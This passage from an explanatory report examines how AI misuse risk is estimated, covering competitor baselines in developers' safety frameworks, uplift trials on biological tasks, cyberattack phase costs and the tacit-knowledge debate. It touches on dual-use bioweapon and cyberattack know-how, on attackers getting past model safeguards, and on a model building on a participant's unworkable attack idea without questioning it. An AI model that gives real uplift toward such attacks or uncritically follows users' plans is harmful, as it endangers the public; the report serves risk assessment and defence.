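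The estimate of zero added harm depends on timing. If all five developers have strong safeguards, the first to drop them adds the full 4 points, and the others add nothing by following. The first could still object that another developer would have done the same within months. If so, its added harm would be the extra successes during those months, and estimating it requires forecasting what competitors will do.

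#### When the zero is wrong

According to Williams and colleagues, lowering safeguards at one company leaves the risk of misuse unchanged only if attackers know about a rival's model with weaker safeguards, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both. Suppose 30 percent of the would-be attackers who use a developer's model would not switch if it refused them, because they don't know another model would help or cannot get it to run. Suppose also that being refused would cut their chance of success from 5 to 1 percent. Averaged over all of that developer's would-be attackers, the safeguards would lower the chance of success by 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 percentage points.

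Williams and colleagues think attackers probably gain something from combining models, since different models have different strengths. The argument that another model with poor safeguards adds no risk is even weaker for accidental harm, such as harm from bad health advice. People who receive bad advice did not seek out the model with the weakest safeguards, so each additional model with poor safeguards exposes more users.

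### Baselines in company safety frameworks

Large AI developers publish frameworks describing the capabilities they consider dangerous and how they will respond to them. In October 2025, Williams and colleagues found that at least six of 13 such frameworks referred, directly or indirectly, to risk relative to competitors' models. Meta's framework of February 2025 came closest to producing the zero in the five-model example. A model reached its critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without "this particular model", so on a literal reading none of the five equal models would qualify.

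Google uses one baseline to classify a model and another to help decide whether to release it. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, defines dangerous levels of misuse capability by the additional expected harm compared with a world without generative AI. When deciding whether the remaining risk of a release is acceptable, Google also considers which other public models are available. If they are similarly capable and have few safeguards, Google says, the marginal risk of its own release is probably low. A model like those in the example would count as adding 4 points in the classification and close to none in the release decision, although Google also weighs its own safeguards, the scale of the release and past misuse.

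OpenAI's governance framework uses a fixed baseline of 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the second of three tiers if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. The help that later chatbots provide therefore doesn't raise the baseline for new models. The second tier for cyberattacks has no fixed date and refers to removing "existing bottlenecks", so its baseline can shift more easily.

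OpenAI's rule on competitors is in a separate document, the *Preparedness Framework*, which has a section on marginal risk. If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), OpenAI promised first to confirm rigorously that the situation had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). It was still using the framework on September 1, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the critical threshold for cyberattacks.

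Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. In the July 2026 version, Anthropic explains that it had previously committed to reducing the risk from its own models to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. But the May 2025 version, which Williams and colleagues quote, included an exception that allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent measures, because Anthropic's own added risk would then be "small".

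Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow the recommendations if other developers don't. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. If Anthropic judges the industry's overall risk to be high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify continuing, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and how the comparison affected its decision. If the marginal risk argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report. Anthropic also commits to saying when a model poses a significant risk, even if it adds little to the risk from other models.

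Anthropic uses a fixed date for one of its thresholds, the development of new biological or chemical weapons. It considers whether the model would let a well-resourced team do work that would otherwise require one of a small number of leading specialists, where "otherwise" could mean, for example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023. That baseline includes chatbots, unlike OpenAI's 2021 baseline, so the same model could show less uplift against Anthropic's baseline.

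A developer that relaxes its safeguards because a rival's are weaker has to know how capable the rival's model is and how well the rival's safeguards work. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can reliably judge either, since competitors keep some safeguards secret and may exaggerate what their models can do. Even assessing one's own model is hard. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model had passed the threshold for stronger protections, but applied them anyway. Misjudging a rival could instead lead a company to drop safeguards that were still preventing harm.

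In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI's researchers prefer honesty about what a company can do alone to commitments it would not keep, but they worry that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

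## What controlled trials of AI assistance have measured

An uplift trial estimates *p₀* and *p₁* by experiment. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to a group that may use AI or a group that may use only the web. Both groups attempt the same task, and the researchers count how many people in each group meet a success criterion set in advance. Assignment is random because volunteers who chose AI for themselves might be better with computers or keener to finish, and the researchers could not separate these advantages from the effect of the AI.

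The success criterion determines how much of the causal chain a trial covers. In the invoice example, researchers could grade the emails that volunteers write, or show the emails to clerks and count how many would pay, but neither measures money lost. Trials on biological weapons are further from the real harm, because researchers cannot let volunteers try to make a weapon. These trials use stand-in outcomes instead, such as a written plan or laboratory work with a harmless virus. A stand-in is useful only if help that improves performance on it also improves performance on the real task, which researchers usually have to assume.

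### Written answers

The best-known early trials, in 2024, graded written plans. At RAND, Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest asked 36 people with different levels of experience to plan a biological attack in small teams, some with a chatbot and some with only the internet. They reported in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* that one chatbot slightly lowered the plans' scores and another slightly raised them. Neither difference was statistically significant, so either could easily be due to chance. The teams used public versions of the chatbots, whose refusals hindered them.

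OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* reports a larger trial with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. On a ten-point scale, access to GPT-4 raised the average accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Completeness rose by 0.82 and 0.41 points, respectively. These gains weren't statistically significant either.

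Zhang and colleagues, mainly from the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, measured a much larger effect with 2025 models. They gave 57 novices questions from eight sets of biology tasks, ranging from multiple choice to problems that took up to 13 hours at a computer. AI made the novices 4.16 times as accurate (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also beat experts who used the web but no AI on three of the four sets that had expert scores. That comparison favours the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

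The average also depends on fewer people than the 57 who took part. Ten participants without a science background answered all the written and multiple-choice questions, while the other 47, who could program, worked on the long computer tasks with or without AI. The ten switched between AI and the web from one task to the next. This keeps differences in ability from affecting the comparison, but what someone learns from a chatbot on one task can help on a later web task, which would make the measured gain too small.

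The models alone often scored higher than the novices who used them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the participants did not use the models as well as they could have, so a more skilled user might gain more than they did. Safeguards made little difference, since almost 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting information with possible weapons uses.

#### Developers' own trials

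AI companies run similar trials before they release models. In April 2026, Anthropic reported one in which biologists with doctorates but no weapons experience had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical errors, any of which would make the procedure fail. Anthropic removed the safeguards from the newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, for the trial.

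| Who wrote the protocol | Number | Average critical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview alone | 5 | 4.0 |

The group with Mythos Preview did significantly better than six biologists who had only the internet. But nobody wrote a complete protocol, and its average was far above the 1.8 errors below which Anthropic would have considered the result notable. The biologists with Opus 4.6 made more errors than those with the older Opus 4.5, who could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three. With groups this small, a difference of one error may be due to the conditions or to chance. Anthropic also points out that there is a large gap between writing even a perfect protocol and carrying it out.

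In another exercise, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological attack. Graders found technical gaps in even the best plans, and noticed that the model sometimes developed a participant's unworkable idea without questioning it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published months later in September, reports similar weaknesses. The company treats that model as capable of helping people make known chemical and biological weapons but not new ones, because its failures limit how far it can replace scarce experts.

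In November 2026, Anthropic reported trials of Claude Mythos 5.2 in which participants had 16 hours to work on one of two scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and the other about rare-earth elements. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the main results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. In one scenario 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without the model, and in the other 14 of the 16 said so. Yet no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

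The figures of 8.4 and 15 days measure time saved rather than a better chance of success. They matter more for a threat model in which a capable team is short of time than for one in which the team would fail however long it worked. They also rely on estimates of how long the work would have taken without AI, made by people who had not done it that way. Such estimates can be wrong, as the largest laboratory trial showed.

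### The Active Site laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps novices do practical work. Earlier hands-on studies had at most ten participants or were short. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They worked in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, from June to August 2025.

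The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the web and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 76 to use the web alone. They blocked chatbots and AI search summaries on the web-only group's devices and network. Both groups could read online forums but not post questions, which a real novice might be able to do. All participants received four hours of training in using AI before they were assigned to a group. They knew which group they were in, but the staff who judged their samples did not.

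Together, the five tasks resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, but with harmless materials. The researchers told participants what to achieve but not how, and participants had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant items. The main success criterion was completing three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus.

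Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed all three, compared with five of the 76 with the web alone (6.6 percent). The risk ratio is 0.79 (95 percent confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are consistent with AI cutting a novice's chance of success to about a quarter or multiplying it by about 2.6.

#### What the trial could detect

Most forecasters had expected far more successes. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent with the web and 40.4 percent with AI, based on simulations from pilot work. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues collected forecasts from 77 people, including 30 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

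| Median forecast or result | Web only | Web and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The low success rates left the trial with little statistical power, which is the chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists. With about 75 people per group, the trial would have had a 90 percent chance of detecting the increase its designers expected. Hong and colleagues estimated that, at the web group's actual success rate of 6.6 percent, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate to about 12 percent. By the standard formula, a trial would need roughly 440 people per group for a 90 percent chance of detecting that difference.

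Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that its result gives some confidence that there was no large effect. The trial supports this better for the success rate itself than for the ratio between the two groups' rates. Four successes among 77 people imply a true rate of roughly 2 to 13 percent, well below the 40 percent the designers had planned for. But if the true rates were 3 percent with the web and 9 percent with AI, the AI group's rate would be three times as high, and the trial could easily have missed the difference.

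#### Signs of a smaller effect

AI seems to have helped most with growing cells, where 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the web group. If AI had no effect, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 6 percent of the time, slightly above the usual 5 percent cutoff for statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner and in fewer attempts.

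Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was larger, at 79.7 against 62.5 percent, and statistically significant. This comparison is less reliable than the one that includes everyone, because AI may have affected who kept attending. The researchers also tested four tasks separately without adjusting for the number of tests. Four independent tests with a 5 percent cutoff have a nearly 19 percent chance of producing at least one false positive.

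Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which starts from weak assumptions, updates them with the results, and gives a range of probable values. Each task informs the estimates for the others, and the model allows for differences in skill between participants. It estimates the effect of AI on a typical task of this kind as a ratio of about 1.4, with a 95 percent probability of lying between 0.74 and 2.62. (The upper limit matches the main result by coincidence.) It also gives an 85.5 percent probability that AI helps at all. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it has less weight than one planned in advance.

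The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and recorded how far each person got. For 21 of the steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the control group completed the step. These results are not independent, since anyone who reaches a late step has already completed the earlier ones, but they suggest that AI helped people start and make progress. Whether that matters for harm depends on the time available. Someone who is further along after eight weeks may finish in the ninth, or may be stuck at a step that AI does not help with.

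Over the eight weeks, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping them, while the web group became more convinced that AI would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as the most useful resource. The web group's opinion is a reason to be cautious about uplift estimates from people who have tried only one of the two conditions, including Anthropic's participants and graders.

### Why the computer and laboratory results differ

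The two studies were run in the same year, and both tested novices against a web-only baseline with many of the same models. Yet the intervals for their ratios, 0.74 to 2.62 in the laboratory study and 2.63 to 6.87 in the computer-based study, do not overlap. One ratio measures accuracy and the other measures task completion, but the gap still needs an explanation.

Laboratory work is difficult in ways that a chatbot cannot help with, which explains why so few people succeeded but not why the ratio between the two groups' success rates was smaller. If AI doesn't affect the practical steps, their difficulty lowers both rates by the same factor. This makes the gain harder to detect but leaves the ratio unchanged.

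The ratio would shrink if the people AI helped past the planning stage were less able in the laboratory than those who passed it unaided, or if the web group eventually worked out the plan. Zhang and colleagues' participants had hours for each problem, while Active Site's had eight weeks and unlimited attempts.

Benchmark questions may also describe problems that a novice would have to describe unaided. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write these questions in technical terms. In the laboratory, a novice has to notice that something is wrong, describe it, and judge whether the answer makes sense. Many seem to have struggled with this. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model identify what went wrong, and people who used AI more did not do better at growing cells.

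Newer benchmarks come closer to these conditions. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 routine tasks in which models interpret raw experimental data. OpenAI argues that tests built on charts and images from scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday results. But the new test measures what a model can do alone, not what a novice can do with its help.

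#### The SecureBio and RAND reanalysis

The models also gave bad advice. In the DNA-assembly task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a method of joining them before starting any practical work. Models should be good at this, because the answer depends only on reading genetic sequences. But this was the one task in which the AI group did not have the higher success rate. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND reviewed the transcripts and laboratory notebooks to find out why in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*

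In the original data, 56 of the 60 people who requested materials had requested the right ones, but only 12 of those 56 (21 percent) succeeded at the practical stage, which suggests a lack of hands-on skill. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of them correct, and later used the wrong ones. They therefore counted what each person used in their last attempt.

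| The AI group in the DNA-assembly task | People |
|---|---|
| Started the trial | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces of DNA | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
| Completed the task | 12 |

Only 29 of the 60 people in the AI group used a workable combination, and 12 completed the task, so the success rate at the practical stage may be as high as 41 percent. At that rate, about 25 would have succeeded if all 60 had used a workable combination. This is probably an upper estimate, because people who identified the right combination may also have been more careful in the laboratory, and the others would then have done worse even with perfect advice. These figures cover only the AI group, so they don't measure uplift, but they suggest that wrong plans held people back about as much as practical work did.

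Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, and that the 2025 models handled badly written prompts much worse. They suggest that trials with newer models could find greater uplift. If better advice doubled the number of people who complete the DNA assembly, and nothing else changed, the share who complete all three core tasks might rise from 5 to about 10 percent. Parry and colleagues report that after learning the 2025 results, but before the reanalysis, the forecasters predicted a median success rate of 7 percent for an AI group in 2026 and 11 percent in 2030.

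### Persuasion

Persuasion trials can measure outcomes closer to real harm than biology trials can, because a chatbot can persuade someone to pay without a skilled human attacker. Hong and colleagues list political persuasion among the subjects in which randomised trials of AI have often produced results that people would not expect from benchmarks. A trial could randomly assign people to talk to a chatbot or a professional fundraiser and record how much they donate. Because donating is an action, the researchers would not have to guess whether a change of opinion leads people to act. The fundraiser would also be a demanding baseline, since an ordinary fraudster is probably less persuasive.

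The result still could not be used directly as an estimate for fraud. A person deciding whether to donate does not face the checks a company applies before paying an invoice, and a research study cannot measure how victims respond when a criminal lies about who is asking. But such a trial would be better evidence of whether the clerk believes the email than a grade for how convincing the email looks.

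Using a trial of open persuasion to predict the effect of a covert campaign could give an estimate that is too high or too low. A chatbot that argues openly can make its whole case in one conversation, while one that covertly slants its answers can argue only when users raise the subject. But users of the covert chatbot may also be less on their guard.

A small effect per person can matter at scale. Among a million users, a shift of 1 percentage point in opinion corresponds to about 10,000 people, though a change of opinion is only a proxy for a change of vote.

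### Applying the results to attackers

Volunteers differ from attackers in ways that could make trials overstate or understate real uplift. Active Site's participants earned an hourly wage, and the rules barred them from studying the tasks outside their sessions. A determined attacker could work for longer, practise prompting or use specialised biology models. But the participants had a working laboratory and materials, and did the tasks separately, without having to combine the results. Hong and colleagues warn against concluding that the participants could have set up a laboratory or finished the whole project by themselves, and advise against using the results as a worst-case estimate.

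The trial also included only novices. A co-author, writing for the nonprofit evaluator METR (2026), argues that researchers should start piloting trials of whether AI helps expert teams develop new weapons. These will be harder to run, because expert teams are difficult to recruit and success in original research is difficult to define. Anthropic's tests with biologists partly address this question, but only through written work.

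#### Trials without safeguards

Active Site's models ran without the safety classifiers that block dangerous requests, and Anthropic removed the safeguards from Mythos Preview. This lets researchers measure what a model can contribute if its protections fail. To estimate the harm from the public product, an analyst must also consider how many attackers would get past its safeguards.

Suppose AI raises success from 5 to 9 percent in a trial without safeguards, and a quarter of attackers would get past the public version's safeguards. If those attackers gain as much as the volunteers did and the rest gain nothing, the average increase is 1 percentage point instead of 4. But the attackers who get through may differ from the volunteers, since people who are good at getting around safeguards may also be good at getting useful answers.

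When a trial leaves the safeguards on, its result depends on how hard the volunteers try to get around them, and a volunteer who meets a refusal may give up sooner than an attacker would. The refusals in the 2024 RAND study are one reason its small differences are weak evidence of what the models could have contributed without safeguards.

#### Models that change during the trial

AI companies release new models faster than researchers can run and publish hands-on trials. A METR author counted four new frontier models during the eight weeks of the Active Site trial. Participants received GPT-5 with about two weeks left and Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week, so the results mostly reflect older models. Hong and colleagues published the trial in February 2026, six months after the last session, when newer models were already available.

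The trial cost 1.9 million dollars, about as much as building a major biology benchmark, but it took a team of four more than a year. METR's author therefore considers a shortage of skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money, and suggests running a large trial about twice a year to check how well quicker tests predict what people can do. Developers would still use the quick tests for each release. This schedule works only if a developer can tighten safeguards after a trial finds a problem, which is not possible for a model that people have already downloaded.

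## Practical obstacles between knowing and doing

Only nine of the 153 people in the Active Site trial completed all three core tasks. To predict whether better advice would raise that number, an analyst has to know which steps stopped the others. A bottleneck is a step so hard or costly that it largely determines whether the whole attempt succeeds.

Suppose an attack has five steps. Four of them succeed 90 percent of the time and the fifth succeeds 2 percent of the time, counting only the attempts that reach each step.

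| Help from a model | Calculation | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.02 | 1.3% |
| Makes the four easy steps certain | 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 0.02 | 2.0% |
| Raises the hard step to 20 percent | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 | 13% |

The hard step matters most because it has the most room to improve, as with the clerk in the invoice fraud. A model could answer every question about the four easy steps correctly and add only 0.7 percentage points to the attacker's chance of success.

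A second bottleneck limits what help with the first can achieve. If one of the four easy steps succeeded only 5 percent of the time, the overall chance of success would start at 0.07 percent. Raising the 2 percent step to 20 percent would still make success ten times as likely, but more than 99 in 100 attempts would fail.

### How multiplication can mislead

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps works only if each probability is conditional on success at the earlier steps. Suppose researchers test five separate groups of volunteers, one group on each step, and half of each group passes. If passing is a matter of luck, the chance of completing all five steps is 0.5^5, or about 3 percent. If the same half of the population would pass every test, anyone who completes the first step also completes the rest, and the chance is 50 percent. The true figure is probably in between. For example,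 if half the people pass each step 90 percent of the time and the other half 10 percent of the time, the pass rate on every test is still 50 percent, but about 30 percent of people complete all five steps.

The success rate on first attempts doesn't show how much repeated attempts would help. Suppose 5 percent of first attempts at a task succeed. If everyone has the same 5 percent chance on each try, someone who tries 20 times has a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once. If instead 5 percent of people have the necessary skill and the rest lack it, trying 20 times helps little more than trying once. Researchers can only tell these cases apart by watching people try again.

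Real attackers may learn from failure, which raises their chances with each try, or they may attract attention. If one failure in ten led to an arrest, the 64 percent would fall to 33 percent.

Retries also affect how much a model's help matters. If advice doubles the success rate of each attempt from 5 to 10 percent and failures are due to chance, the chance of succeeding within 20 tries rises from 64 to 88 percent, a factor of only 1.4. If the advice instead doubles the share of people who have the skill, it doubles the number who ever succeed.

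A chain of steps also describes only one route to harm. An attacker with ten independent routes, each with a 1.3 percent chance of success, has a 12 percent chance that at least one works. The chance is lower if the routes share a step that could fail. For example, ten ways of deceiving a company all fail if the fraudster has no bank account to receive the money.

Analysts who describe an attack in too much detail can overlook other ways it could succeed. Murray and colleagues found that narrow steps are easier to estimate and to match with a benchmark. But an expert who estimates whether a state's hackers would get into a network can draw on everything such groups have done, while an estimate for one specific method leaves out the others. Experts may also imagine different attacks when they estimate narrow steps, so that the combined figure describes none of them. The researchers therefore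 stop dividing a step when dividing it further would add more error than it removes. They also leave out steps that are useful to the attacker but not necessary, and steps whose failures they have already counted.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Many of these errors make the total too low, and critics cite them as a general objection to estimates that multiply steps. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, names the pattern and illustrates it with an August 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination and gave each a 50 percent chance, for a total of about 2 percent. After Trump had passed four of them, Silver's figures implied a 25 percent chance of passing the other two, while the prediction-market probability was 74 percent.

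Yudkowsky argues that people underestimate an event's likelihood when they multiply the probabilities of its stages because they use unconditional probabilities, neglect alternative routes, and prefer middling numbers. A forecaster who is reluctant to say "90 percent" can make almost any event look unlikely by adding stages. Even forecasters who try to use conditional probabilities tend to adjust too little. For example, someone who only imagines that Trump has won the early contests will change their view of the later ones less than someone who has watched it happen.

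Jeff Kaufman had used the method to estimate the chance that cryonics, freezing people in the hope of reviving them later, would work. Yudkowsky called that estimate an egregious example of the fallacy. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Kaufman replied that he had used conditional probabilities and that cryonics had only one plausible route to success. He accepted that conditioning properly is hard and that this is a reason to trust such predictions less. But businesses routinely multiply the rates for each step to estimate what share of potential customers will buy, and Kaufman considers this much more accurate than guessing the share directly.

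The business example works because a company can count how many visitors reach the checkout and how many of those pay. Researchers could collect similar counts for invoice fraud. Nobody has such counts for biological attacks, so experts have to imagine attackers who have already passed the early steps, which is the kind of judgement Yudkowsky says people make badly.

Going through the steps can also correct an estimate that was too high. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons programmes at George Mason University, gives an example in the Hear This Idea interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*. A former Soviet weapons scientist told her that terrorists could easily make an anthrax weapon. She asked the scientist to go through the whole process, and at each stage the scientist mentioned more knowledge, technology or people that the terrorists would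 need. By the end, the scientist thought it was not so simple. Former US weapons scientists changed their minds in the same way.

Any long list of requirements makes an event seem less likely, so the fallacy could explain part of this change. But the scientists knew the work first-hand, and they may have called it easy at first because they had forgotten how long it took them to learn.

### The cost of each phase of a cyberattack

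Cyberattacks offer better evidence about bottlenecks because investigators have reconstructed many of them in detail. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) looked for where AI could most reduce an attacker's costs. They analysed more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with databases of past incidents, and from these chose seven representative types of attack, including malware and phishing, which uses deceptive messages. They divided attacks into seven phases, using a standard scheme from the defence company Lockheed Martin.

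The 12,000 records show what attackers used AI for but not what each phase of an attack costs, so the researchers asked ten of Google's security experts to estimate the working days and money needed to repeat 13 major attacks, all from 2010 or later. The experts assumed that a Google security specialist of median skill would do the work without AI. The researchers valued the time at $500,000 a year and defined a bottleneck as any phase that takes at least 10 percent of an attack's total resources.

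| Phase | Average share of resources | Attacks where it was a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information about the target | 19.2% | 7 |
| Preparing the tools | 35.9% | 9 |
| Delivering them to the target | 8.3% | 4 |
| Exploiting a weakness | 9.8% | 4 |
| Installing software on the target's system | 3.2% | 2 |
| Controlling it remotely | 6.4% | 3 |
| Achieving the attack's aim | 17.6% | 5 |

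The last figure falls to 11 percent without the 2020 SolarWinds attack, in which that phase was exceptionally expensive.

An attack's cost is the sum of the costs of its phases, whereas its probability of success is the product of their probabilities. Help with one phase can therefore save at most that phase's share of the cost. If AI made preparing tools free, for example, an average attack would still cost 64 percent as much as before, so the same budget would pay for about 1.6 times as many attacks. But if the attacker couldn't previously complete that phase, the help could make the attack possible.

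To find out where AI might help, the researchers tested Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 private challenges in which it had to break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. It solved 11, succeeding in 40 percent of attempts on challenges about avoiding detection, 30 percent on malware, 11 percent on gathering information, and 6 percent on exploiting weaknesses. The researchers inferred possible cost reductions from these results. They proposed measuring the time AI saves compared with human experts but reported only success rates, so the size of any saving is uncertain.

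The researchers link avoiding detection mainly to installing software and controlling it remotely. Together these phases take less than a tenth of an average attack's resources, so the model did best where there was little cost to save. They could still matter if defenders catch most attackers there. In the invoice fraud, convincing the clerk costs almost nothing but fails nine times in ten, so a definition based on cost would miss that bottleneck. Murray and colleagues emphasize the likelihood of each step more, an approach they think may apply to more kinds of risk.

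The success rates are out of date because they come from Gemini 2.0 Flash, an early 2025 model. The cost shares do not depend on any AI model, but they describe the work of a skilled specialist. A novice might struggle most with a phase that takes a specialist an afternoon.

### The argument from tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people gain by doing and find hard to pass on in words. For example, an experienced biologist might see that cells are healthy without being able to explain how they can tell. If an attack requires this kind of skill, a correct and complete answer from a model might still not be enough to carry it out.

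Much of the historical evidence comes from Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who, with a colleague, interviewed former Soviet and US weapons scientists. She argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2015) that biological weapons programmes rarely achieve the expected results, however much a state invests. In the podcast interview, she says that only the United States and the Soviet Union succeeded in developing such weapons, and that their success was limited. At one Soviet institute, leading civilian virologists needed about five years to learn weapons work, even with training from another institute's specialists. US scientists told her that, starting from nothing, they needed about two decades.

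When the Soviet Union moved production of an anthrax weapon to a plant in Kazakhstan, the staff received detailed instructions and samples but could not make the weapon with these alone, according to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. Production took five years, and the staff filled the gaps in their knowledge only after a team from the institute that had designed the weapon came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the plant's equipment, staff and local conditions took three years of experiments.

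She says that some knowledge belongs to a team and is lost when its members separate, and that people sometimes pass on skills without either side noticing. Her argument therefore does not depend on biology requiring unusual dexterity. Instructions also need adapting because water, equipment and staff differ from place to place, and a novice may not be able to tell whether a model's suggested adaptation is right. Each stage of developing a weapon requires different expertise, so help with one stage does not remove the bottlenecks in the others.

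These cases are weaker evidence about people who have AI. The staff in Kazakhstan had documents, but a chatbot can also answer questions, and so do part of what the visiting specialists did. It could not replace the experiments or teach skills that the specialists did not know they had.

#### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo ran the largest known biological weapons programme outside a state. It had millions of dollars to spend, and a former doctoral student in virology led the biological work. In the early 1990s the cult repeatedly sprayed places in and around Tokyo with material it hoped was toxic or infectious, but apparently harmed no one. In 1995 its members attacked the city's subway with the nerve agent sarin.

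In *Aum Shinrikyo*, Yuki, Hough and colleagues (2011) investigated the cult's biological and chemical weapons programmes through interviews and correspondence with former leaders. Richard Danzig, who led the project, said that biology requires a "hands-on feel", while trained people can follow a recipe in chemistry (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011).

Bleek concludes in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that the cult probably never obtained a dangerous strain. Even if it had, Bleek thinks it would have struggled to grow the strain, and its crude methods of spreading it would have made few people ill. As in the five-step example, the cult had to get through several steps, and it was very unlikely to succeed at more than one of them, so help with any single step would probably not have been enough. Its repeated failures also look more like a fixed lack of skill than bad luck.

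But Bleek attributes the failures as much to the cult's bungling as to the difficulty of biology. The cult sprayed one product even after tests on mice showed no ill effects. A competent adviser would have objected, which takes judgement rather than manual skill. The cult's use of sarin also shows why analysts should consider alternative routes to harm. An estimate that covered only biological weapons might have correctly predicted no casualties from them but missed the sarin attack that killed people.

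### The case that inexperience is a weak barrier

In October 2026, scientists at SecureBio argued that biosecurity experts rely too much on attackers' lack of experience. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, and their co-authors, who have about 60 years of laboratory experience between them, object that people use the term for everything from measuring liquids to expert intuition. They separate these skills by how long a novice needs to learn them:

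| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Following a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to different conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

Some researchers accept that expert judgement is a real barrier for novices, but argue that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only foundational skills and that many procedures tolerate mistakes. They say these skills are well documented and quick to learn. US universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in the biological sciences in 2022, around 7,500 students enter an international competition in engineering biology each year, and some teenagers have grown gene-edited bacteria at home.

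These figures show that many people can learn laboratory work, but most of them had teachers. The teenagers are more like an unsupervised attacker, though they are probably unusually keen, and nobody has counted those who tried and gave up. The low success rate in the Active Site trial suggests that inexperience stops most people for at least eight weeks, which is compatible with learning times of "weeks to months". Rodriguez and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND traced many of the trial's failures to wrong advice rather than clumsy work.

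Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, also argue that people overrate tacit knowledge. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. They also report that three AI models from 2024 gave accurate guidance on producing a live virus from synthetic DNA. Nobody followed the guidance in a laboratory, so this result doesn't show whether a user could carry it out.

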